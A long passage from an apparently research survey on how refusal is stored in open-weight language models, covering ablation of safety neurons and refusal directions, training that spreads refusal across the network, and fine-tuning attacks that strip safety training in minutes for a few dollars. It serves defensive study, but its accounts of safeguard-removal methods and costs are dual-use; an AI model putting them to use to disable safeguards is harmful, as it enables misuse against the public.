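The evidence is also mixed for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *SAFEx* (2025) found that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-MoE, or 0.2%, reduced the refusal rate by 22%. That is a large effect for so few experts, but most refusals remained. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that safety training worked best when it adjusted a much larger share, about 10 to 15% of the experts in each layer. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that refusal appeared to be concentrated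 in a few "safety experts", but this pattern largely disappeared once the analysis included every expert the model selected for a token.

### The dispute over a separate safety subspace

A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. If safety had its own subspace in the weights, developers could protect it during fine-tuning, and an attacker could remove it without damaging anything else. Ponkshe et al. tested whether such a subspace exists with four experiments on models ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found safety entangled with general learning. They took the difference in weights between each base model and its aligned version. They also trained the base models on safe responses alone, to get a difference that reflected less general instruction tuning. The main directions of these differences were the candidates for a safety subspace.

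In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the safer models on either mathematics problems or harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update along the candidate directions. They compared this with keeping an equal share of the update along random directions. The models that kept the candidate directions did better at mathematics after training on mathematics and gave more harmful answers after training on harmful examples.

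Training on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data gave the same pattern. Before this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a mathematics accuracy of 0.47 and a harmfulness score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. When Ponkshe et al. kept only the part of the update along the leading half of the candidate directions, accuracy rose to 0.55 and harmfulness to 1.80. With a random half, the figures were 0.52 and 1.68. In the second experiment, they tried to remove the harmful part of such an update by deleting the candidate directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as with random deletions, but mathematics accuracy fell more.

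To check whether a safety subspace existed somewhere else, Ponkshe et al. compared the main directions of different updates, using an overlap score from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (identical). In the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between harmful and useful fine-tuning, not between harmful fine-tuning and alignment, which might be expected to share a safety subspace because they push safety in opposite directions. In the fourth experiment, they compared activations. Those from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts.

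Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, come closer to treating safety as separable. They scored components of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights by their importance for safety minus their importance for general ability, then used the highest-scoring components as the starting point for a safety adapter. Using this starting point with CAT, an existing training method, raised the average score on general tests from 56.58 to 76.84, compared with 82.17 before safety training, and lowered the average attack success rate from 19.1% to 10.2%.

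The comparison with random components weakens the case for a separate safety region. Starting from randomly chosen components gave a general ability score of 76.38, so almost all the recovered ability came from something other than finding the safety-critical ones. Finding them seemed to matter more for safety, since the random version had an attack success rate of 15.8%. However, the paper reports identical attack results for the random components and for another selection method in all seven tests, which may be a copying error. With a second training method, ReFAT, the located components did only slightly better than random ones, with a general ability score of 82.18 compared with 80.93 and an attack success rate of 9.7% compared with 10.6%.

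### Why refusal can be fragile and safety entangled

The ablation studies and the subspace experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Wei et al. also found that the parts of the model most important for safety were important for general ability, so removing them without first excluding the shared parts wrecked the model. They disabled refusal by removing only the parts that mattered for safety but not for general ability. Ponkshe et al. tested the main directions of the weight differences without first subtracting those that mattered for general ability, so their results do not rule out a small set of directions specific to safety. The results do count against the stronger claim that safety as a whole occupies a region of its own.

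Broad overlap in activations doesn't rule out a refusal direction either. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts each activate a 100-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces share 99 directions, with the remaining pair at right angles. The overlap score would be 0.99, but a direction they don't share could determine whether the model refuses. Ponkshe et al. also recorded activations at the last token of the response, whereas Arditi et al. looked at them just before the response begins, when the model is about to comply or refuse.

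Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful. An ablated model may likewise retain much of what it learned about harm without acting on it.

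This favours the person removing the safeguard, who only has to break one part that refusal requires. A developer who wants to filter harmful changes out of a fine-tuned model has the harder task of separating them from the useful learning they are entangled with.

Locating that part does not make it easy for the developer to protect, either. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless instructions. With 10 training examples, freezing about two-thirds of the weights reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it reduced the rate only from 94% to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original refusal mechanism, so the model could stop refusing even though the frozen weights had not changed.

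## Training experiments that spread refusal across the network

If refusal is easy to remove because it depends on too little of the network, a developer could train the model so that refusal depends on more of it. Several teams tried this in 2025 and 2026. Refusal in their models withstands the removal of neurons, attention heads or refusal directions much better than it does in ordinary models. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from spreading refusal, because extra training on refusals sometimes produces most of it by itself.

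### Training without the usual refusal mechanism

The basic procedure in all these methods is to find the parts of a safety-trained model that refusal relies on, switch them off, train the model to refuse harmful requests without them, and then switch them back on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the model's output and the desired refusal. Neurons held at zero can't help reduce that difference, so training has to build refusal from the rest of the network.

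A single round of this training might only move the weakness, since the model could learn to refuse with another small set of neurons, which an attacker would find by running the same search again. Developers try to prevent this by repeating the procedure on newly found neurons, or by switching off random neurons during training (dropout) so that the model can't rely on any one small set. They also train on harmless requests, because otherwise the model could learn to refuse everything.

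SafeNeuron, a method from early 2026, freezes the safety neurons so that training cannot change them, and trains the rest of the network to prefer refusals over harmful answers. *Moving the Safety Barrier* (2026) describes a similar freeze, which means any newly learned refusal must come from outside the safety components already found. But frozen neurons, unlike ones that are switched off, still work during training, so a model that already refuses with them has less error left to correct.

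Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, switched off safety neurons to spread refusal across the network. They retrained ten models on about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then searched each retrained model for safety neurons again and removed the ones they found. Under this attack, the original models gave harmful answers to 80 to 279 of the 313 prompts, and the retrained models gave harmful answers to 1 to 44.

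### Dropout on attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, studied four Llama and Qwen chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 784 or 1,024 attention heads each. For every harmful prompt, they ranked the heads by how strongly their outputs lay along the refusal direction and switched off the highest-ranked ones. In one example, switching off 50 heads made Llama-3-8B answer a request it had refused.

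Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions, switching off each head with a probability of 50%. All heads stayed on for harmless instructions. When they removed heads from the retrained models, harmful answers increased much more slowly than in the originals, even though they recalculated the refusal direction first. Four kinds of jailbreak had succeeded against the original models in 38 to 100% of cases. After the training, the success rate exceeded 4% in only two of the 16 combinations of model and jailbreak, both on Qwen2-7B (8% and 21%).

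The retraining had little effect on the models' usefulness. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 65.0% to 63.8%, and the rate at which each model refused safe prompts that sounded dangerous changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. However, Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals and did not train a version on the same instructions with every attention head active. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of dropout from that of additional refusal training.

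### Removing one refusal direction after another

Coalson and Hong did run a control of this kind for their "fail-closed" training method, which works on refusal directions. In each of ten rounds, they search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse while removing every direction on the list from its activations:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

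Here h is the vector of activations at one point in the network, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions on the list. If h is (3, 4, 5) and the list covers the first two axes, h′ is (0, 0, 5), so the model has to refuse using the third axis. Training removes the listed directions only on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, it keeps the model's output close to the original model's.

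For the control, Coalson and Hong trained a version of Llama-3-8B in which each round removed only the newest direction. Both versions learned several directions that caused refusal when added to the activations. When they removed all ten directions at once, the attack success rate rose to 97% for the control but only 1% for the model trained with the full method. The control therefore had several refusal directions but little redundancy, much like an ordinary model.

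A real attacker would search the finished model for a new direction. Coalson and Hong did this with two search methods on four models. Removing the direction they found succeeded in 44 to 93% of cases on the original models. After fail-closed training, it succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases on three of the models, while on Llama-3-8B it succeeded in 0% with one search method and 17% with the other. CAT, an existing defence, trains the model against small disturbances to its input and does not deliberately spread refusal. Across the four models, the attack succeeded in an average of 5.5% of cases with CAT and 2.5% with fail-closed training, so spreading refusal is not the only way to resist it.

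Fail-closed training also helped against the removal of safety-critical weights, the method Wei and colleagues had used, but it protected models less well. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. The retrained models lost about 19% of their accuracy before the rate passed 85%. An attacker could still remove most refusals this way but would be left with a less capable model.

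The training takes about two forward and two backward passes per update, compared with one of each for ordinary fine-tuning. Its main side effect is that models refuse more safe prompts that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B answered 98% of these before the training and 92% afterwards, while Gemma-2-9B fell from 100% to 76%. Coalson and Hong got similar protection from a LoRA adapter with about 5% as many parameters as the model. A developer who used that version would need to merge the adapter into the model before release so that users could not leave it out.

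### Distributed safety alignment compared with ordinary safety training

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, made the most direct comparison between concentrated and distributed refusal. Their method, distributed safety alignment, combines a fixed set of switched-off neurons with random dropout. (A neuron here is a whole processing unit, not a single weight.) To choose the fixed set, they estimate how much the refusal error would rise without each neuron:

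change in error ≈ −a × (∂L/∂a)

Here, a is the neuron's activation and ∂L/∂a is how fast the error L changes as the activation increases. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a ∂L/∂a of −0.3 scores 0.6, so switching it off should make refusal less likely. The 8,000 neurons with the highest scores stay off throughout training, and each of the others has a 15% chance of being off at any token. The model trains on 2,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and on harmless prompts with neurons switched off in the same way.

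Xie and colleagues then pruned the finished models, which means permanently switching off selected neurons. They searched each model separately, using two measures of how differently a neuron responds to harmful and harmless prompts. The strongest of their main pruning tests removed the neurons that either measure selected. The table shows how many of 313 harmful prompts each model then answered:

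| Model | Original | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | Distributed safety alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 175 | 137 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 203 | 151 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
| Llama 1B | 210 | 131 | 114 | 37 |
| Llama 3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 8B | 221 | 142 | 54 | 7 |

Before pruning, Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful answers after either ordinary safety training or distributed safety alignment, so a standard safety test would have rated the two versions as equally safe. After pruning, the version with ordinary training gave 245 harmful answers and the distributed version gave 9. The distributed version also remained useful, still answering every harmless test prompt and scoring 81.8% on school mathematics, compared with 80.7% before pruning.

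The table probably exaggerates the benefit of spreading refusal. Xie and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with only the fixed set, with only dropout, and with neither, which is plain fine-tuning. These versions gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers, so most of the improvement from 245 to 9 did not require the full method. The ordinary safety training in the table followed a separate published recipe, which Xie and colleagues did not tune for this comparison. Plain fine-tuning on refusals may itself have spread refusal more widely, but they did not measure that.

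The benefit also varies between models. On Llama 3B, ordinary safety training came close to the full method (22 harmful answers against 7), and SafeNeuron was barely better than ordinary training. The method did little for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text, on tests with unsafe images. After pruning, that model gave 231 harmful answers out of 313, compared with 243 for the original.

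Training took 14.6 minutes and 61 gigabytes of memory in the test of computing requirements, and the finished model runs as fast as before. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on safe prompts that sounded dangerous rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%. With a fixed set of 1,000 neurons instead of 8,000, the model gave no harmful answers in the main pruning test, but it answered only 32.5% of harmless prompts.

### Updating the list of safety neurons during training

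*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to refuse harmful prompts both with and without its safety neurons while a developer fine-tunes it for another purpose, such as classifying film reviews. To find these neurons, the method trains a simple classifier at each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then selects the 5% of neurons that the classifier weights most heavily. It repeats this search every 200 training steps because the most important neurons may change as the model's weights change.

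Two further steps keep the training stable. The first penalises differences between the model's outputs with the safety neurons on and off. The second applies when the update for safety would harm the film-review task, or the reverse. It picks one of the two updates at random and removes the part that conflicts with the other.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. After training on film reviews, removing safety neurons succeeded in 81 to 89% of cases without a defence, 21 to 28% with SafeNeuron and 2 to 4% with NeuronGuard. They also left out parts of the method on the Llama model:

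| Version of the training | Attack success rate | Film-review accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 71% | 92% |
| No penalty for differing outputs | 78% | 89% |
| No handling of conflicting updates | 80% | 59% |
| Safety neurons chosen only once | 29% | 92% |
| Full NeuronGuard | 4% | 92% |

Refusal training alone helped far less in Gao and colleagues' experiment than in those by Xie and colleagues. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter with 750 harmful prompts, while Xie and colleagues changed about three-quarters of the model's parameters and used 2,000. The pruning searches also differed. Switching off the safety neurons without the penalty for differing outputs did slightly worse than refusal training alone, so forcing the model to refuse without its usual neurons was not enough in this experiment.

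NeuronGuard reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy on film reviews fell by one to three percentage points, but Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 65% to 58%. Searching more often also makes training longer. Training took about 14 minutes with a search every 200 steps and 44 minutes with one every 50. With a search every 800 steps, it took about 10 minutes, but the attack success rate rose to 26%.

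### Which attacks the researchers tried

An attacker who knows about these defences can adapt to them, for example by searching the model again after each round of removal. The four main studies tested different attacks, and none of them tested harmful fine-tuning:

| Method | Repeated search and removal | Removal of a refusal direction | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-head dropout | Not run | Not run | Not run |
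| Fail-closed training | Not run | 0 to 17% success | Not run |
| Distributed safety alignment | 39 of 313 harmful answers after the third round (Qwen2.5-7B) | 289 of 313 (Qwen2.5-7B), 17 of 313 (Llama 3B) | Not run |
| NeuronGuard | 9% success | Not run | Not run |

The results for repeated removal are encouraging. Xie and colleagues had to remove 8,004 neurons from their version of Qwen2.5-7B to weaken refusal as much as removing 183 did in the original. They had switched off 8,000 neurons during training, so the two figures may be related. Gao and colleagues also let the attacker use a more flexible search that can detect combinations of neurons, which succeeded in only 5% of cases. SafeNeuron did much worse on both of their tests, with attacks succeeding in 42% of cases for repeated removal and 33% for the flexible search.

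Refusal directions are a more serious problem. With its refusal direction removed, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave 299 harmful answers, and distributed safety alignment reduced that only to 289. This is probably because thousands of neurons can contribute to refusal while all acting through the same direction in the activations. The same training worked much better on Llama 3B, where it reduced harmful answers from 133 to 17.

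Someone who runs a model can also write the first few words of its answer, so that it appears to have already agreed to the request. Fail-closed training reduced this attack's average success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the attack still succeeded in 83.5 to 87.5% of cases on Llama-3-8B.

Ying and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't retrain the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, also explicitly exclude harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they consider. They switch off safety neurons gradually during training, starting with the most influential, and found that attacks removing three times as many neurons as before had little success against the resulting models. The NeuronGuard experiments include fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, but the defence is active throughout, so they do not show what happens if someone else fine-tunes the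 model later.

Anyone can also avoid these defences more easily by downloading the original models, since the researchers all started from models that were already public. To prevent this, a developer would need to apply the training before the first release and keep the earlier weights private.

### Why redundancy need not slow fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues give a mathematical bound that helps explain both the strength of distributed refusal and its limits. Suppose the model refuses as long as its refusal margin r is above zero, and each neuron j contributes an amount c_j to that margin. If an attacker removes up to K neurons, then:

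remaining margin ≥ r − √(K × Σc_j²)

Spreading the same refusal margin over more neurons protects against an attacker who can remove only a limited number of them. For example, if 100 neurons contribute 0.1 each to a margin of 10, the sum of squares is 1, so removing 25 neurons leaves a margin of at least 5. If four neurons contribute 2.5 each instead, the sum of squares is 25, and removing all four can leave nothing.

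The bound assumes that the remaining neurons keep contributing as before, but fine-tuning changes their contributions. Each training step calculates how to change every trained weight to make a compliant answer more likely, then adjusts all of those weights slightly. Fine-tuning does not require identifying the critical neurons first, and a step takes the same amount of compute whether refusal depends on ten neurons or 10,000.

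Spreading refusal across more neurons does not necessarily make it harder to remove by training. Suppose the refusal score is the sum of each neuron's activation a times a trainable weight w, and each training step lowers every w by 0.1 × a. The score then falls by 0.1 × Σa² per step. A single neuron with a = 1 and w = 10 gives a score of 10, which takes 100 steps to reach zero. A hundred neurons with a = 0.1 and w = 1 give the same score and also take 100 steps. If those hundred neurons instead have a = 1 and w = 0.1, the score is still 10 but reaches zero in one step. The speed of removal depends on Σa², which can stay the same or even increase when the same score is spread over more neurons.

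In real networks, some kinds of redundancy could slow fine-tuning. If backup mechanisms stay dormant until the first one fails, training may have to weaken them one after another. Ten equally strong backups might then take about ten times as long to remove as one. That would still be a small obstacle if ordinary refusal training can be removed with a few steps of fine-tuning, as the estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests.

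Existing evidence also gives little reason to expect these defences to offer much resistance to fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened refusal even when they froze the weights most important for safety. The defences also use fine-tuning to reorganise refusal, which took Xie and colleagues less than 15 minutes. An attacker could run a similar procedure with compliant answers in place of refusals.

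## Fine-tuning experiments that remove safety without locating it

Unlike ablation, fine-tuning can remove refusal without anyone locating it in the model, using only examples of the desired behaviour. Experiments since 2023 have found that a few examples and a few minutes of training can be enough.

### Why a short run is enough

For a request x and a desired answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

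loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the next token, given the request and the tokens before it. Training applies a push of 1 − p to that token's logit, so unlikely tokens get the largest push. A token at 1% gets a push of 0.99, while a token at 90% gets 0.10.

A safety-trained model that already knows a harmful answer is unlikely to give it mostly because it is unlikely to start answering. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of opening with compliance and, once it has done so, a 90% chance of giving the harmful answer. The overall chance is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. Raising only the first probability to 90% brings the overall chance to 81%. If the model lacked the knowledge, training would have to correct tokens throughout the answer, and a handful of examples could not supply the missing facts.

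A few fine-tuning examples may also affect many kinds of request. The ablation studies found that different categories of refusal share a common core, so weakening refusal of one harmful request probably weakens refusal of others.

### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat and the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They then tested each model on 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many got a 5, the most harmful rating:

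| Training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (varies with the system prompt) | 0 to 5.5% | 0 to 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience with no harmful content | 87.3% | 72.1% |
| One pass through a harmless instruction dataset | 31.8% | 16.1% |

Training Llama on the ten harmful examples took five steps. The same training cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The obedience examples matter mainly for closed models, where a company can screen its customers' training data. None of the moderation systems that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them. Nobody screens the data when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model, so harmful examples don't need to be disguised.

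The harmless dataset did less damage, but people who fine-tune on such data would cause that damage unintentionally. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Mixing 500 examples of safe responses into the harmless data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the initial 5.5%. Doubling the number of safe examples did not reduce the rate further.

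Larger models were not much harder to change. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. The fine-tuned model also stopped refusing most requests that involved copyright, which the training data did not cover. Its MMLU score was 0.63, compared with 0.62 before fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals but did not score how useful the harmful answers were, so their result is stronger evidence that the model complied than that its answers were dangerous.

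The cost soon fell. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the time to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. These prices cover only computing, so part of the drop from $200 comes from a difference in what the researchers counted.

The changes fit in an adapter of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can add to their own copies of the model. Someone who wants to remove a model's safety training can therefore train the adapter once and let everyone else download it. The same convenience attracts developers to safety adapters.

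### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for this speed. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then inserted an apologetic refusal at the start of answers from the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because the model tended to continue the refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve good test scores by changing little more than the opening of a response.

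To find out whether it does, they compared the safety-trained and base models token by token as both processed the same harmful answers. They measured the difference with KL divergence:

KL divergence = Σ p log(p / q)

p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token, and the result is zero if they are identical. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training encourages this, because people who write example refusals rarely begin with half a harmful answer. A model that always opens with a refusal therefore receives almost no penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

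Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed those same early tokens most. The attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In another experiment, the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens during training, and the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter. A company that sells fine-tuning could use the penalty to protect its models, but someone training a downloaded model would leave it out.

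Qi and colleagues also trained the model to break off and refuse after it had started a harmful answer. This lowered the success rate of attacks that write the first 5 to 40 tokens of the response from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%. Harmful fine-tuning still worked, though in several cases less well. Shallow refusal helps explain why a few fine-tuning steps are enough to remove it, but deeper refusal is also learned, and further training can change it.

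Later work has confirmed that the depth depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that presents training examples in stages. Across three models, this method suppressed unsafe responses about three times as strongly as standard training did. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 on the researchers' measure, compared with 3.3 for standard training.

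*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also revises the view that alignment is shallow. In its experiments, a model's activations still contained a clear signal of harm well into a harmful answer, and the signal got stronger as the answer continued. It showed up mainly when researchers inserted a token that normally marks the start of the assistant's turn. Recognition of harm therefore goes deeper than the decision to refuse. But a safeguard that inserted these tokens and acted on the signal would be extra software, which the user of an open-weight model could choose not to run.

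### One test for 21 models

These early studies used different models, training data and judges, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues applied one procedure to 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The set included base models, chat models and five versions of a Llama model with added defences. The nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench* were:

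- harmless fine-tuning, either of all the weights or with LoRA
- harmful fine-tuning, either of all the weights or with LoRA
- harmful fine-tuning in another language
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a harmful request comes with a particular kind of jailbreak
- changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt, with no change to the weights.

For the eight kinds that involve training, an automated search tried 40 configurations on each model. The researchers kept the result with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lost no more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. The ninth kind took too much compute to search, so they used one fixed configuration.

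Every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one kind of tampering. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. The attack with the highest average score, 0.84, was a form of jailbreak-tuning that sets the model's other goals against its safety training. It also produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. Harmful fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82, and LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, averaged 0.81.

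The threshold depends on the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks with the main judge and 0.76 with a second one, although the two ranked the models by harmfulness in mostly the same order. Choosing the best of 40 attempts also raises the scores, but a real attacker would do the same. Because the search also costs money, an attacker may spend more on an unfamiliar model than the price of one successful run.

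Small models looked slightly more resistant mostly because they wrote worse answers. After malicious tampering, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.76 and 0.84, respectively. They refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%), but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

Hossain and colleagues ran fewer tests on two larger models, with 30 attempts per attack. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. Jailbreak-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, close to the 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no evidence that larger models are better at retaining refusal under these attacks.

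### What harmless training does to newer models

*TamperBench* also confirms that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after training on passages from books, far below the 0.85 average for malicious attacks. But the search selected the most harmful result here too, so 0.35 is closer to an unlucky outcome than a typical one.

The damage varies widely between models and tasks. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, training on summaries of conversations raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 23.4%, but on a Gemma model only from 1.8% to 2.0%. After training on school mathematics, the rates were 3.3% for Llama and 2.9% for Gemma. The original model's safety score is therefore a poor guide to the safety of the fine-tuned version, so a company that fine-tunes a model needs to test the result.

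### Why Llama and Qwen show opposite patterns

If safety training left some lasting resistance, chat models should be harder to tamper with than the base models they came from. Hossain and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3 and the reverse in Llama 3. After malicious tampering, the chat version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and the base version 0.84, where a higher score means less resistance. The chat versions of Llama usually scored higher than the base versions, and the difference was clearest at 1 billion parameters.

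Separating the refusal and quality parts of the StrongREJECT score helps explain the difference. The chat version of Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests after tampering, compared with 9% for the base version, and its harmful answers were also somewhat less specific and convincing. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, the refusal rates were almost equal (11% and 10%), and most of the difference came from answer quality.

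The base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B both refused 10% of requests. The chat version wrote better answers and so scored slightly higher, probably because its general training in following instructions survived the tampering. When the researchers read ten responses from the untampered 1-billion-parameter base model, nine continued the user's prompt instead of replying to it.

After tampering, the 8-billion-parameter chat models refused about as often as the base models, so their extra safety training had little lasting benefit. Qwen3-4B may be an exception because its refusal rate was higher, but a difference of six percentage points offers little protection.

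### Removing refusal compared with adding ability

A model that stops refusing is only as dangerous as its knowledge allows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the combined effect:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous subjects × share of dangerous requests answered

The safety gap is how much this number increases when someone removes the safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 51 harmful examples and tested them on biology. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the fine-tuned ones answered up to 95%. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test, which ranged from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

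If compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both models, the gap is 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. The larger model can refuse just as reliably as the smaller one before the change and still become more dangerous after it. A developer who tests only the intact model will miss this, because better refusals hide the growth in knowledge.

The formula is a rough proxy because it multiplies results from two different sets of questions, and a model that picks the right option from a list may not be able to explain a difficult procedure. Random guessing would also score about 25% on the multiple-choice test. On the other hand, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that the toolkit includes only two ways to remove safeguards, so a more thorough attacker might find a larger gap.

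Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in larger models and did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy. Removing the refusal direction, which requires locating it first, caused almost no loss in answer quality.

OpenAI tested how much further an attacker could go with gpt-oss-120b (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, to make it comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming a skilled attacker with expert data, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of up to seven figures in dollars.

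In biology, part of the apparent gain came from removing refusal. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. The further training, which included web browsing and specialist material, also improved some abilities, but the modified model remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others.

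The cybersecurity tests separate the two effects more clearly because the released model never refused those tasks. Training on 264 hacking challenges improved results on professional-level problems only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3, and none completed the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which the brief specialist training did not fix.

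According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the modified models did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

OpenAI was assessing its own product before release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data or better tools might have produced larger gains. Their result covers only one model, from 2025. An attacker who removes refusal from a more knowledgeable model gets its extra knowledge without any specialist training. They expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

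### The cost compared with leaving out an add-on

The table sets these costs beside that of leaving out CLEAR, the gated safety adapter described earlier:

| Change | Model | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out CLEAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No training | Attack success rises from 0.50% to 32.25% |
| Fine-tune on 10 harmful examples | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 5 steps | Most harmful rating rises from 0.3% to 50.0% of responses |
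| Fine-tune against refusal | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200, including data | Refusals fall from 95% to 0.6% |
| Fine-tune against refusal | Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes, under $0.50 for computing | Safety training removed |
| Fine-tune against refusal | Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes, under $2.50 for computing | Safety training removed |
| Train for new abilities | gpt-oss-120b | Assumed budget of up to seven figures | Some gains in biology, little in cybersecurity |

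If refusal is in a Llama 3 model's weights instead of an add-on, removing it takes minutes of training and costs a few dollars. It also takes suitable examples and enough skill to run the training, which probably stops more casual users than the price does. Fine-tuning may also damage the model's answers, whereas leaving out an add-on leaves the backbone exactly as it was.

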